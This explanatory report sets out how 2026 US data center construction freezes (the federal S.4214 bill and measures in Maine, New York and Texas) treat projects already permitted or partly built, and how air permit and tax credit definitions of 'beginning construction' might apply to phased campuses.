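# US data centers already permitted or under construction when a construction freeze begins

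## What does a construction freeze stop?

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers and their electrical and cooling equipment. The largest ones now serve the companies that train and run AI models. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that a one-gigawatt site draws as much electricity as around a million American homes. Opposition to data centers grew through 2026, mostly over electricity bills, water and noise, and cities, counties, states and members of Congress responded with construction freezes. A construction freeze, or moratorium, is a legal halt on building data centers or on the approvals they need, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met, such as the passage of new rules.

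The effect of a construction freeze depends mainly on what it lets developers finish, because projects are at different stages when it begins. Some consist of little more than an option to buy land. Others have permits and a partly finished building. Others already run computers in one building while crews pour the foundation of the next.

State senator Carrie Hamblen, one of the lawmakers behind a proposed statewide moratorium in New Mexico, called it one of several means to try to stop Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus in Santa Teresa for Oracle and OpenAI. But the pause under discussion would apply to new large-scale data centers, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). If Jupiter does not count as new, the moratorium could pass without stopping it.

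### One project, from land to power

Stargate Abilene, the OpenAI and Oracle campus in Texas, costs $32 billion, covers more than 450 soccer fields and needs as much electricity as the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The developer of a campus this size has to complete roughly nine steps, several of which overlap, and their order varies. Construction times have been measured, but paperwork times differ so much between counties and utilities that only rough ranges make sense.

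The developer first secures land and applies to the city or county for the approvals the local code requires, such as a rezoning, a special-use permit or site plan approval. This can take a few months, or more than a year if neighbors oppose the project. The city council or county commission can reject the application. It can also suspend the whole approval process, which is how most local moratoria work.

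Air and water permits come next, usually from a state environmental agency. Backup diesel generators need an air permit, and so do gas turbines if the site makes its own power. The federal Clean Air Act gives the agency up to a year to decide on a complete application for a large new source of pollution. Permits for smaller sources tend to take months. A stormwater permit for a building site takes about two weeks under the federal general permit. Water and sewer service is often a local matter. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) describes a municipal utility authority that froze water and sewer service to data centers at the request of the towns that govern it.

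A data center also needs electricity, which *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) called the biggest roadblock to getting AI infrastructure online. The utility studies whether its network can carry the load and signs a contract with the developer, and someone builds the substation and perhaps new transmission lines. This takes a year or two if it goes well, and new lines can take much longer. The contract is also a serious financial commitment. Virginia will require 14-year terms and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for one gigawatt, for contracts signed from January, according to the consultancy Rystad Energy in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). The utility, the regional grid operator and the state utility commission can each hold up a project at this stage, even if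 it has every building permit it needs.

No agency approves the financing, which typically closes over some months once the developer can show lenders a site, a power contract and a tenant. Epoch AI estimated a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A freeze can still disrupt financing, because lenders may hesitate over a campus whose later buildings might never get permits. The size of this effect is unclear. An Epoch AI case study of Anthropic from August 2026 found financing unlikely to be the immediate blocker to compute growth. But the Associated Press reported in *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) that two days after the November elections the Nasdaq stood 11% below its peak on worries that costlier borrowing would slow data center construction.

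Physical work starts with clearing and grading the land, which takes weeks or a few months. This work requires coverage under a stormwater permit and usually a local grading permit. Epoch AI counts a project as started at the first visible clearing or construction, though a lawmaker might well choose a later point.

Builders then lay the foundations and put up the shell, which takes very roughly six months to a year for a large building. The local building department issues the permits, often building by building, and its inspectors can order work to stop. After the roof is on, electricians and mechanical contractors install transformers, switchgear, backup power and chillers, and technicians bring in the racks of chips and wire them together. Epoch AI by default allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation for the interior fit-out, racks and networking, and longer if the cooling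 or power equipment is late. Inspectors can hold up the electrical and mechanical work, but a county that has approved a building usually has no further say over which computers go into it. The chips make up about two thirds of the cost, on Epoch's figures.

Last, the utility energizes the building, or connects it to a working power supply, which takes days or weeks if the substation is ready. The utility can withhold the connection, and the local building department can withhold the certificate of occupancy. The sites in Epoch AI's 2025 survey took, or were expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of capacity.

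On a phased campus, a developer builds and switches on several buildings in stages, so the construction steps repeat for each building. Epoch AI judged from a September 2025 satellite image that the first two buildings at Abilene were probably fully operational. Eleven months later, an aerial photograph in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) showed sections of the campus still under construction. A freeze written in terms of "projects" has to account for sites where some buildings are finished, some are half built and some are barely started.

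### Applications, approvals and physical work

A freeze can apply to new applications, approvals or physical work. A freeze on new applications stops an authority from accepting requests after a certain date, but the authority still decides those it already has. A freeze on approvals stops it from granting permits or connections, even to developers who applied long before. A freeze on physical work forbids construction, whatever permits the developer holds.

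With no exemptions written in, they treat the same projects quite differently:

| Project on the day the freeze begins | Freeze on new applications | Freeze on approvals | Freeze on physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bought, nothing filed | Stops | Stops | Paperwork can go on, building cannot |
| Applications filed, no decisions yet | Continues | Stops | Paperwork can go on, building cannot |
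| All permits and connections approved, no work begun | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| One building running, a second half built with all its approvals, a third with nothing filed | Only the third stops | Only the third stops | The first keeps running, the other two stop |

Most state action in 2026 has targeted approvals. The Texas environmental regulator stopped issuing data center permits in September and resumed its reviews on November 17, according to Rystad Energy. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, has approved no new large data center connections since August. It is waiting for an audit report due by December 10 and a meeting of the state utility regulator on December 17. Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, effectively got a moratorium by asking the state's environmental regulator to pause permits (DCD, *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*).

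A freeze on new approvals would miss much of the planned capacity. Rystad Energy found that about half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or roofed, and that only 16% of the planned capacity it expects to see built still needs approval. The 16% is a forecaster's estimate and depends on what counts as an approval. A project with zoning, an air permit and a finished shell is still unapproved if ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has not agreed to connect it. On a campus built in phases, the fourth building may need a permit that the developer has not yet applied for. An approvals freeze could therefore affect some sites that appear well under way.

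A freeze also takes time to reduce the supply of new data centers, because construction takes a year or more and buildings approved beforehand continue to open during the freeze. An 18-month pause, the length New Mexico lawmakers have suggested, could end before the gap in new capacity became visible.

A freeze on physical work would affect projects immediately, and the leading federal proposal is for a moratorium on construction itself. This type of freeze is also the most vulnerable to legal challenge, because a developer's constitutional arguments grow stronger the more it has invested, as The Legal 500 explains. Lawmakers can soften any freeze by grandfathering, which exempts projects that had reached a stated stage (the qualifying step) before the cut-off date. The choice of qualifying step can matter more than the length of the freeze.

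### Megawatts and chips

Developers, regulators and analysts measure these sites in different units, and mixing them up can produce errors of a third or more.

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment. Facility power adds cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI has put facility power at around 1.3 times IT power, and elsewhere at 20 to 50% above it. Both are measures of capacity, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity. A headline about a "one-gigawatt data center" may refer to any of these, or to what the campus might reach in five years.

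Analysts measure computing capacity, which neither unit captures, in H100-equivalents, so that they can compare sites with different chips. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100, the Nvidia chip that was the industry's standard in 2023 and 2024.

For example, a campus with 1,000 megawatts of facility power has about 770 megawatts of IT power if the ratio between the two is 1.3. Nvidia's server with eight H100 chips draws at most about 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so the campus could run about 600,000 H100s (slightly fewer in practice, because storage and networking also use power). If the same buildings were filled with newer chips that do twice as much computing per watt, the campus would have 1.2 million H100-equivalents with the same 1,000 megawatts.

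A construction freeze limits data centers' power capacity, but it is less effective at slowing AI because owners can still replace old chips with better ones in existing buildings.

### Where matters stand in early December 2026

The main bill in Congress, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would impose a national moratorium on building AI data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards. It has few sponsors, though a group of House members and members-elect urged its passage on November 17 (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). One Republican senator, Josh Hawley of Missouri, has also called for a moratorium (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). The bill lapses with the current Congress in January. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said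 in Edwards's *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (2026) that a similar proposal would probably return but that its momentum was unclear. The next Congress will be friendlier to one, with Democratic majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But President Trump opposes freezes, and in July he demanded that New York reverse its own (Stan, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would be about 30 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate, and the party is not united on this. On December 3 Trump signed a law, supported by 46 House Democrats, that speeds up permits for power plants, pipelines and transmission lines. The law also limits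 the power of federal agencies to revoke permits for projects in operation or under construction, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump signs bipartisan bill to speed up US energy and infrastructure projects*. That would make it harder for a later administration to freeze construction by revoking federal permits.

A national freeze in 2027 therefore looks unlikely, and the states matter more. In July, New York became the first state with a statewide pause, which covers projects above 50 megawatts, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). By November 7, the Associated Press had called 34 of the November governors' races, and 12 of the winners support bans or moratoria. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to order a pause by executive order on her first day, but her spokesperson would not tell KRWG how long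 it would last. Texas is more important. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has pledged a moratorium from January 19 until the legislature passes new protections, but she said on Fox News that she does not think she can stop projects already approved, according to *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* in the newsletter Energy News Beat.

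## Which projects do the freezes of 2026 cover?

The leading federal bill would stop work at every large AI data center in the country, even on half-finished buildings. The main state freezes of 2026 are much milder because they only stop agencies from granting further approvals.

Most of these texts apply only to data centers above a size threshold, set between 20 and 75 megawatts. The thresholds matter a lot to a small cloud company but little to frontier AI developers, whose campuses of several hundred megawatts or more exceed all of them. For those campuses, the exemptions and the rules on what counts as one project matter more.

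### The federal bill

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S.4214) in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026. Ocasio-Cortez's companion bill in the House is H.R.9442. Under the act, building or upgrading "new or existing" AI data centers "may not commence or proceed" from the day of enactment until Congress has met certain conditions.

Because the bill uses the word "proceed", the freeze also covers construction already under way. The bill has no exemption for a developer who holds a permit, has poured a foundation or has signed a contract for power. It also has no exemption for work to make a half-finished building safe, though the government seems very unlikely to object to that.

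The bill's operative words are "new or existing", but early press reports gave a different impression. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quoted "legislative text" that applied to "all new AI data center projects". Under that wording, the owner of a half-built campus could have argued that its project was not new. The quoted words are not in the bill, and a U.S. Senate draft from the evening before the introduction already has "new or existing", so the newspaper was probably quoting a summary. The bill's title and the heading of its main section mention only "new" data centers, which a developer's lawyers would certainly bring up. However, courts normally turn to titles and headings when the operative words are ambiguous, and "new or existing" is fairly clear.

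Under the bill, an AI data center consists of all the buildings, equipment, structures and "other stationary items, such as server racks," that meet three conditions:

- They are on one site, or on sites that are "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected".
- The same company owns or operates them, or companies under common control do.
- They either serve to develop or run AI models "at scale", or they exceed 20 megawatts and have the kind of power or cooling that AI chips need. The second test requires racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts, or liquid cooling.

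A phased campus normally counts as one data center under the bill. If its first building already runs AI models, the second and third buildings are additions to an existing AI data center, so the bill stops them.

Since the bill exempts nothing, grouping buildings together mainly prevents a developer from dividing a campus into 19-megawatt pieces. The grouping would matter far more if Congress amended the bill to exempt data centers already under construction, because one started building might then exempt the whole campus, including buildings that exist only on a site plan. Such an amendment would need a narrower definition, or at least a separate rule for later phases.

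One of the two tests in the third condition, "at scale", has no definition or minimum size, so a five-megawatt cluster that serves a popular chatbot might count. The other test is more precise. Two of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers in one rack can draw about 20.4 kilowatts, just enough to meet it, and newer AI racks draw much more. An air-cooled storage facility with ordinary racks would fall outside this test at any size. The bill does not specify whether the 20-megawatt limit refers to IT power or facility power, but its reference to the "total peak power load" of all the buildings and equipment suggests facility power. If facility power is 1.3 times IT power, the limit would correspond to about 15 megawatts of IT power.

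The first test covers buildings that "are used" for AI. The owner of an entirely new site could argue that its unfinished building is not yet in use and so is not an AI data center. This argument probably fails, because the second test covers facilities "designed" for dense racks or liquid cooling, and a ban on building new data centers would make no sense if it applied only to finished ones.

### What counts as upgrading

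The most important undefined word in the bill is "upgrading", because its meaning determines whether owners may replace old chips with better ones. If they may, the owner of the 1,000-megawatt campus in the earlier example could legally double its computing capacity during the moratorium.

The argument for including chips starts from the bill's definition of an AI data center, which covers equipment as well as buildings and gives server racks as the example. A company that replaces a rack of old chips with new ones has upgraded its equipment in the ordinary sense of the word. Much of the bill's findings also concerns the dangers of AI itself, which depend on computing capacity rather than floor space.

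But the bill consistently pairs upgrading with construction. One condition for ending the moratorium is that communities gain the power to approve or reject any construction or upgrading that affects them. Another is that data centers built or upgraded afterwards create union jobs with prevailing wages and registered apprenticeships. These conditions suit a new cooling plant or a bigger substation, but it would be odd to require a community's approval for replacing servers. The phrase "stationary items" also fits a rack bolted to the floor better than the chips inside it.

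The broader reading seems more likely to win for whole racks, which the definition mentions, and it is weaker for individual servers. Several related cases are easier:

- Replacing a broken chip with an identical one is a repair.
- Adding cooling or power equipment to an existing hall is clearly an upgrade.
- Installing the first chips in a finished but empty hall is probably part of construction, so the bill would forbid it.
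- Software is outside the definition, which covers only physical things. Developers could go on training better models with the hardware they have.

The bill does not direct any agency to write regulations that would settle the question. A court would probably decide it, perhaps after a company had already installed the chips.

### Enforcement and end of the federal moratorium

S.4214 specifies no fine, prison term or other penalty, and it has no provision for private lawsuits. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance.

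Unlike the state freezes, S.4214 would stop developers who already have all their permits, and control over future permits gives the government little leverage over them. The bill's lack of a penalty may matter less than it seems, because the Justice Department could probably ask a federal court to order the work to stop, and few lenders would want to finance a building that is illegal to finish.

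The moratorium also has no end date. It lasts until Congress passes laws on several subjects, including federal approval of AI products before release, protection against job losses, and the effects of data centers on electricity bills and the environment. One of these laws must expressly end the moratorium. These conditions cannot bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without meeting them.

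The bill would also prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers in any country without comparable laws. A developer with a frozen building in Texas, for example, could not ship its chips to a campus in the Persian Gulf unless the host country had adopted similar rules.

### Maine's bill and the project in Jay

Maine came close to enacting the first statewide freeze. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have barred municipalities and state agencies from accepting applications or issuing approvals until November 1, 2027, for data centers with a load of 20 megawatts or more. The House passed the bill 79 to 62 on April 14 and the Senate passed it 21 to 13, the Sun Journal reported.

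The bill covered approvals for the "development, construction or operation" of a data center and exempted nobody, however far along the project was. It did not prohibit physical work, so a developer could have legally finished a building and then found that the town could not issue the last certificate needed to open it.

It was also vague about campuses. The definition referred to a freestanding structure or a facility within a larger one, and no rule added up the load of neighboring buildings, so a developer might have tried to build several 19-megawatt data centers side by side.

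The committee had a more careful version in front of it. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* had the same threshold and end date, but it added up the load on contiguous parcels under common ownership or control. It also let developers ask the state utility commission for an exemption. To qualify, a developer needed two things before the law took effect:

- control of the site, through ownership, a purchase agreement, a long-term lease or an option
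- a binding grid connection agreement, or written confirmation from the utility that the site had enough capacity without upgrades at ratepayers' expense

The developer also had to show that it could sign a construction contract and secure financing promptly, and that the project would not materially raise other customers' costs or harm water supplies. The developer did not need to have started building. The qualifying steps concerned land and electricity, so a half-built data center without a power contract could not qualify.

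Amendment B also limited later phases. An exempt data center could not use more power than its application had documented unless the commission approved the increase, and the commission could approve no more than 100 megawatts in total through the utility's lines. Without such a limit, a developer could get an exemption for a small first phase and then build a much larger campus under it.

Representative Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, confirmed in IT Brew's *Maine's data center moratorium suspends large projects* that Maine lawmakers had considered exempting projects and decided against it. Attempts to add an exemption for proposed projects in Jay and Sanford also failed, according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026).

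Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill over a $550 million plan to turn a former paper mill in Jay into a data center. The mill had closed in 2023, and the town had worked on the plan for two years. In her veto letter (Maine governor's office, 2026), Mills wrote that the project was under contract and had received several permits. She expected it to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. She considered a moratorium appropriate in general and would have signed the bill if it had exempted the Jay project.

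Sachs had told IT Brew that there were no plans in the state for a data center above the threshold. Tony McDonald, who is involved in the Jay project, said the ban would stop it. Amendment B might have saved both the project and the moratorium, but only if the developer had a written commitment from the utility, and the veto letter does not mention one.

The legislature sustained the veto the following week. Mills instead set up an advisory council by executive order, according to *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council* from the Maine governor's office. Maine therefore has a study but no freeze.

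### New York's order and New York's bill

New York has one freeze in force and another on the governor's desk, and they treat partly built campuses in nearly opposite ways.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14. Under the order, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation must pause discretionary permits for building or expanding data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. These can include air, water, wetlands and stormwater permits. The order does not affect local zoning and building permits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) notes, so a project that needs no discretionary permit from the department may be able to continue. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

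An application can go ahead if the department had determined before July 14 that it was complete, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). This unusual cutoff comes fairly early in the process, since "complete" means that the department has what it needs to carry out its review. The order has no exemption for construction that has begun. A developer that has not started building could therefore get its permits if its application was complete in time, while the owner of a half-built campus could not get a new air permit for its next building's generators.

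The order covers expansions, but it is unclear whether a developer could avoid the order by counting each phase of a project separately. DataBank, which wants to expand its data center in Orangetown, has argued that the order does not apply to it. Its lawyer told the Rockland County Business Journal that the second phase needs 15 megawatts and that both phases together stay below the 50-megawatt threshold. DataBank's case does not settle the question because the project is under the threshold either way.

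Accounts of the end date also differ. Hochul announced a year-long moratorium, and Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, describe a pause of up to one year. But the pause ends when the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, completes a statewide environmental review. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the order sets no deadline for the review. The freeze could last more than a year if the review takes that long.

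The bill, A11560 in the Assembly and S10642 in the Senate, passed on June 4. For one year, it would halt the environmental department's permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more. Projects that have begun construction by the effective date are exempt, and so are renewals and modifications of existing approvals. The developer of a phased campus could rely on the construction exemption if the whole campus counts as one project, and might use the modification exemption to add a building under a modified permit. It is hard to say how much work counts as beginning construction.

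The bill is stricter than the order for most developers, but the order is stricter for the owner of a half-built campus that still needs a state permit. The bill has a lower size threshold and would add permanent rules on renewable energy, labor and public hearings. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) called it "more-stringent" than the order. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers the governor's approach, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026).

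Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill. WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026) reported on November 25 that she had not yet acted. If she signs it and leaves her order in place, the exemption for construction that has already begun would presumably not help a project above 50 megawatts whose application was incomplete in July.

As of May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid, and more than eight of those gigawatts had joined the queue in 2025. Much of this capacity will never be built, but the queue shows that the order mainly affects plans and applications rather than large campuses already under construction.

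### The two pauses in Texas

Texas had two overlapping pauses this fall, and one of them continues. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT to audit data centers seeking grid connections and to deny connections to those that fail. He presented this as a pause on all new data centers. ERCOT replied that it could only hold up grid connections for projects requesting at least 75 megawatts, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

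That left out smaller projects and campuses that build their own power plants instead of connecting to the grid. It also left out El Paso, the Panhandle and parts of East Texas, where ERCOT does not run the grid.

On September 21 Abbott closed most of these gaps by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's environmental regulator, to issue no permits to data center projects until ERCOT finished its audit. The Texas Tribune's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026) describes the change as a response to developers who were avoiding ERCOT by generating their own power.

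The second pause had no size threshold and no exemption for projects under construction. It also covered permits "related to" data centers, which could include those for a gas plant that a separate company is building to supply one, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026). The order stopped TCEQ from issuing permits but did not clearly stop it from working on applications, so a developer could wait in line during the pause and perhaps lose little time. Permits that TCEQ had already issued stayed valid.

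People soon disagreed about what the order covered. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, reported that the advocacy group Public Citizen and the mapping group FracTracker had counted 35 permitting actions by Texas regulators in the following weeks. TCEQ insisted that it was complying, according to Foxhall (2026), in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*. Differences in wording may partly explain the disagreement. Abbott's letter referred to all permits sought by data center projects, whereas TCEQ described its pause as covering infrastructure "directly supporting" data centers, a phrase that leaves more room for judgment.

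TCEQ resumed its reviews after about eight weeks, before ERCOT's audit report was due. AP's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) described this as the end of Abbott's directive. ERCOT's own hold continues, so an off-grid campus in Texas can now get its permits, but a large one that depends on the grid has to wait.

### Other proposals

In *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, calls for a "time-bound" national halt to the "approval and construction of new data centers". The recommendation specifies no duration or size threshold, and it leaves open whether the next building on an existing campus counts as new. The institute also recommends that any federal law let states and towns adopt stricter rules, so a local freeze could continue after a national one ended.

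Bills in other states used different qualifying steps. *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* (Urwin, 2026) describes a Maryland bill that would have stopped construction of new data centers but exempted existing facilities and those with all their permits. That exemption would be hard for a phased campus to meet, since the developer may not have applied for the later buildings' permits. A Virginia bill would have halted applications for new sites, including rezonings and special-use permits, until July 2028 or until utilities had connected every data center already waiting for power. Some local governments, including several in Minnesota and Michigan, have also adopted pauses.

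The table compares the main texts. "Upgrades" means replacing chips in a building that already operates, which the freezes on approvals seldom affect.

| Freeze | What it halts | Size threshold | Expansions | Upgrades | Exemptions | End date and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill (S.4214/H.R.9442) | Physical work | None if used for AI "at scale"; otherwise over 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling | Halted | Halted, but "upgrading" has no definition | None | When Congress passes the required laws and expressly ends it; lapses in January unless enacted |
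| Maine, LD 307 | Applications and approvals, state and local | 20 MW | Halted if they need a new approval | Only if they need a new approval | None | November 1, 2027; vetoed in April |
| New York, Executive Order 62 | Discretionary state environmental permits | 50 MW | Halted if they need such a permit | Only if they need such a permit | Applications already complete by July 14; research, education, manufacturing and medical facilities | When the state finishes its review; in force |
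| New York, A11560/S10642 | State environmental permits | 20 MW | May escape as part of a begun project or as a permit modification | Probably exempt | Construction already begun; renewals and modifications; the same types of facility as the order | One year after taking effect; awaits the governor |
| Texas, ERCOT pause | Grid connections | 75 MW requested | Probably halted if they request that much | Only if they need a new connection | Off-grid projects and areas outside ERCOT | After the audit; in force |
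| Texas, TCEQ pause | Issuing of state air and water permits | None | Halted if they needed a permit | Only if they needed a permit | None stated; permits already issued stayed valid | Ended November 17 |
| AI Now proposal | Approvals and physical work | None stated | Unclear | Not mentioned | None stated | "Time-bound", with no length given |

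## When has construction begun on a campus built in phases?

New York's bill would exempt data center projects that have begun construction, but on a campus with eight buildings, each building has its own construction start. A drafter seeking more precision would probably borrow an existing definition. Federal agencies have used several for decades, mainly for air pollution permits and wind and solar tax credits. These definitions differ in what counts as a start and how much of a site one start covers.

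### Air permits

The Clean Air Act's permit rules for large new sources of pollution, in 40 CFR 52.21, can apply to a data center's generators and turbines. The rules use two similar terms, "commence" and "begin actual construction", for different purposes.

"Commence" started out as a grandfathering test. When Congress created the permit program in 1977, it exempted facilities on which construction had commenced by August 7 of that year. The definition picked out pending projects that were far enough along to escape the new requirement, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's own account in EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026). The owner must hold all the permits it needs before construction, and must also have done one of the following:

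- begun a continuous program of physical construction on the site
- signed binding construction contracts that it cannot cancel or change "without substantial loss"

Either way, the owner has to finish within a reasonable time.

A developer can meet the contract option without starting physical work. The definition sets no minimum for a substantial loss, so a construction contract with a large enough cancellation fee should qualify. The developer pays that fee only if it cancels, so a company that intends to build anyway can use this option at almost no cost. The permits are harder to secure, because no developer can get them in the last week before a cut-off date.

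Air permits also expire. Under the Illinois Administrative Code's *Permit Expiration* rule, which follows the federal one, an approval lapses if construction does not commence within 18 months, stops for 18 months or more, or takes unreasonably long. The limit on breaks in construction does not apply between approved phases, but each phase must commence within 18 months of its approved start date. A developer with a phase approved in 2026 to start in January 2030 would have until July 2031 to start it.

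States have added their own conditions. New York's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. Tit. 6 §§ 231-3.7* allows one extension of up to 18 months. Under Rhode Island's *Phased Construction Projects* rule, regulators reconsider the required pollution controls before each independent phase, so the approval remains valid but its conditions can become stricter.

A freeze could use the 18-month rule to exempt later phases without exempting them forever. The rule would be fairly easy to meet, since the developer proposes the dates and needs to do only a modest amount of work to start each phase. If a freeze stopped physical work for 18 months, it could also unintentionally cause the developer's air permits to lapse, unless the agency extended them or lawmakers paused the 18-month period.

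It is illegal to "begin actual construction" without a permit. Since 1980 the term has meant permanent physical work on an "emissions unit", the part of a facility that emits pollution. Laying a unit's foundations or underground pipes counts, but clearing or grading land and ordering equipment do not. A developer could meet this test by pouring a concrete pad for one backup generator, probably for well under a million dollars.

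For decades EPA defined the start of construction broadly. A 1986 memo included work on anything needed to accommodate the polluting equipment, and a 1993 memo included a retaining wall and excavation work at one site. EPA explained in 1996 that regulators would find it harder to refuse a permit to a company that already had "equity in the ground."

EPA has since changed its position. In September 2025 it told Maricopa County, Arizona, that the county could let the chipmaker TSMC put up the core and shell of a factory building before getting its air permit. In May 2026 EPA proposed to write this approach into the federal rules. Under the proposal, developers could excavate, drive piles and pave before getting an air permit. They could also build foundations, walls and roofs, provided these had no features designed specifically for polluting equipment. They would build at their own risk, since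 the permitting agency could still refuse the permit.

The rule was still a proposal in October, according to National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review* (2026). If EPA adopts it, the rule won't apply in some states until EPA updates their authority, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers and Air Quality*. Outside Indian country, the rule covers only major sources, and states have more freedom in how they permit smaller ones.

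In Truthout's *Trump's EPA Wants to Fast-Track Construction of Gas Plants, Data Centers*, David Baron, a lawyer at Earthjustice, objected that heavy investment before a permit makes it politically hard to reject a project. Keri Powell, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, said that a gas plant could be almost finished except for the technology at the center of the permit decision. EPA now answers that the Clean Air Act is about emissions and that Congress showed no concern for the balance of power between regulators and applicants. That may be a good reading of the statute, but it does not remove the political pressure Baron described.

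The proposed definition would work badly in a freeze. Developers want construction to begin as late as possible under air law, because they need a permit from then on, but as early as possible under a grandfathering clause. A finished shell with no generators might not have "begun" under EPA's proposal, so a freeze that cited the federal definition could halt work on it. If EPA adopted the proposal after the freeze took effect, the exemption might shrink without a vote by lawmakers. They could avoid this by writing out the full test in the freeze law.

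### Tax credits for wind and solar power

The 2025 budget law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act ended tax credits for most new wind and solar projects, but gave more time to those that began construction before July 5, 2026. Projects that begin later must be in service by the end of 2027 to qualify. Whether a project gets the extra time therefore depends on when it began construction, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had already defined.

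Under older guidance, including Notice 2018-59, a developer could begin construction either by starting physical work "of a significant nature" or by incurring at least 5% of the project's total cost, according to JD Supra. Notice 2025-42 then removed the 5% option for everything except solar facilities with an output of up to 1.5 megawatts, according to Holland & Knight's *Beginning of Construction for Solar and Wind Facilities*. The old rules still applied to projects that had started before September 2, 2025, as Orrick's *IRS Issues Guidance on Beginning of Construction for Wind and Solar Facilities* (2025) notes.

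The physical work test is very cheap to meet because it concerns the nature of the work and sets no minimum amount or cost. Work at a factory counts as well as work on the site, though items from a supplier's ordinary inventory do not, according to Wipfli's *IRS Notice 2025-42*. McGuireWoods' *IRS Notice 2025-42 Leaves Beginning of Construction Guidance for Wind and Solar* concludes that work on a project's main power transformer should still qualify. One might cost around $5 million. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, a data center campus with 1,200 megawatts of IT power would cost about $53 billion. If a freeze used the IRS test, the developer might be able to meet it for the whole campus by spending about 0.01% of the budget.

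The 5% test would require about $2.6 billion for the same campus, but spending that much would not necessarily commit the developer to the site. About two thirds of the campus's cost is computing hardware, so the developer could spend the $2.6 billion on chips and install them somewhere else if it lost the exemption. A drafter could close this loophole by excluding computing hardware from the test. The threshold would then be about $840 million, and most of that money would go into buildings and electrical equipment, which are harder to move.

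The IRS dropped the 5% option to stop developers from manipulating their eligibility, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Clean Energy Credit Sunset*. President Trump's executive order of July 2025 had asked for a stricter rule, telling the Treasury to restrict broad safe harbors unless a developer had built a "substantial portion" of the facility, as the accounting firm EY reports. The notice did not make that a general requirement. One transformer would hardly meet such a standard, but a freeze that used it would need to define "substantial" by a percentage or a stage of construction, or leave a court to decide what it means.

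After starting construction, a wind or solar developer must also maintain a continuous program of significant physical work, though the IRS excuses delays from severe weather, permits, custom components, financing and supply shortages, according to The Tax Adviser. Squire Patton Boggs' *New Internal Revenue Service (IRS) Guidance on One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) explains that a developer doesn't have to show continuous work if it puts the facility in service within four calendar years after the year construction began. A project that started in early 2026 has until the end of 2030, based on the dates in EY (2025). A developer that meets the deadline could therefore do a little work in the first year and pause for the next two.

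Each turbine on a wind farm can be a facility of its own, but the IRS may treat them all as a single project based on facts such as a common owner, adjoining land, a shared substation, common permits, one construction contract and one loan. Starting work on some of the turbines then counts as starting construction on all of them. In one IRS example, foundations for 10 of 50 turbines were enough. Many phased data center campuses would probably qualify as single projects under these criteria.

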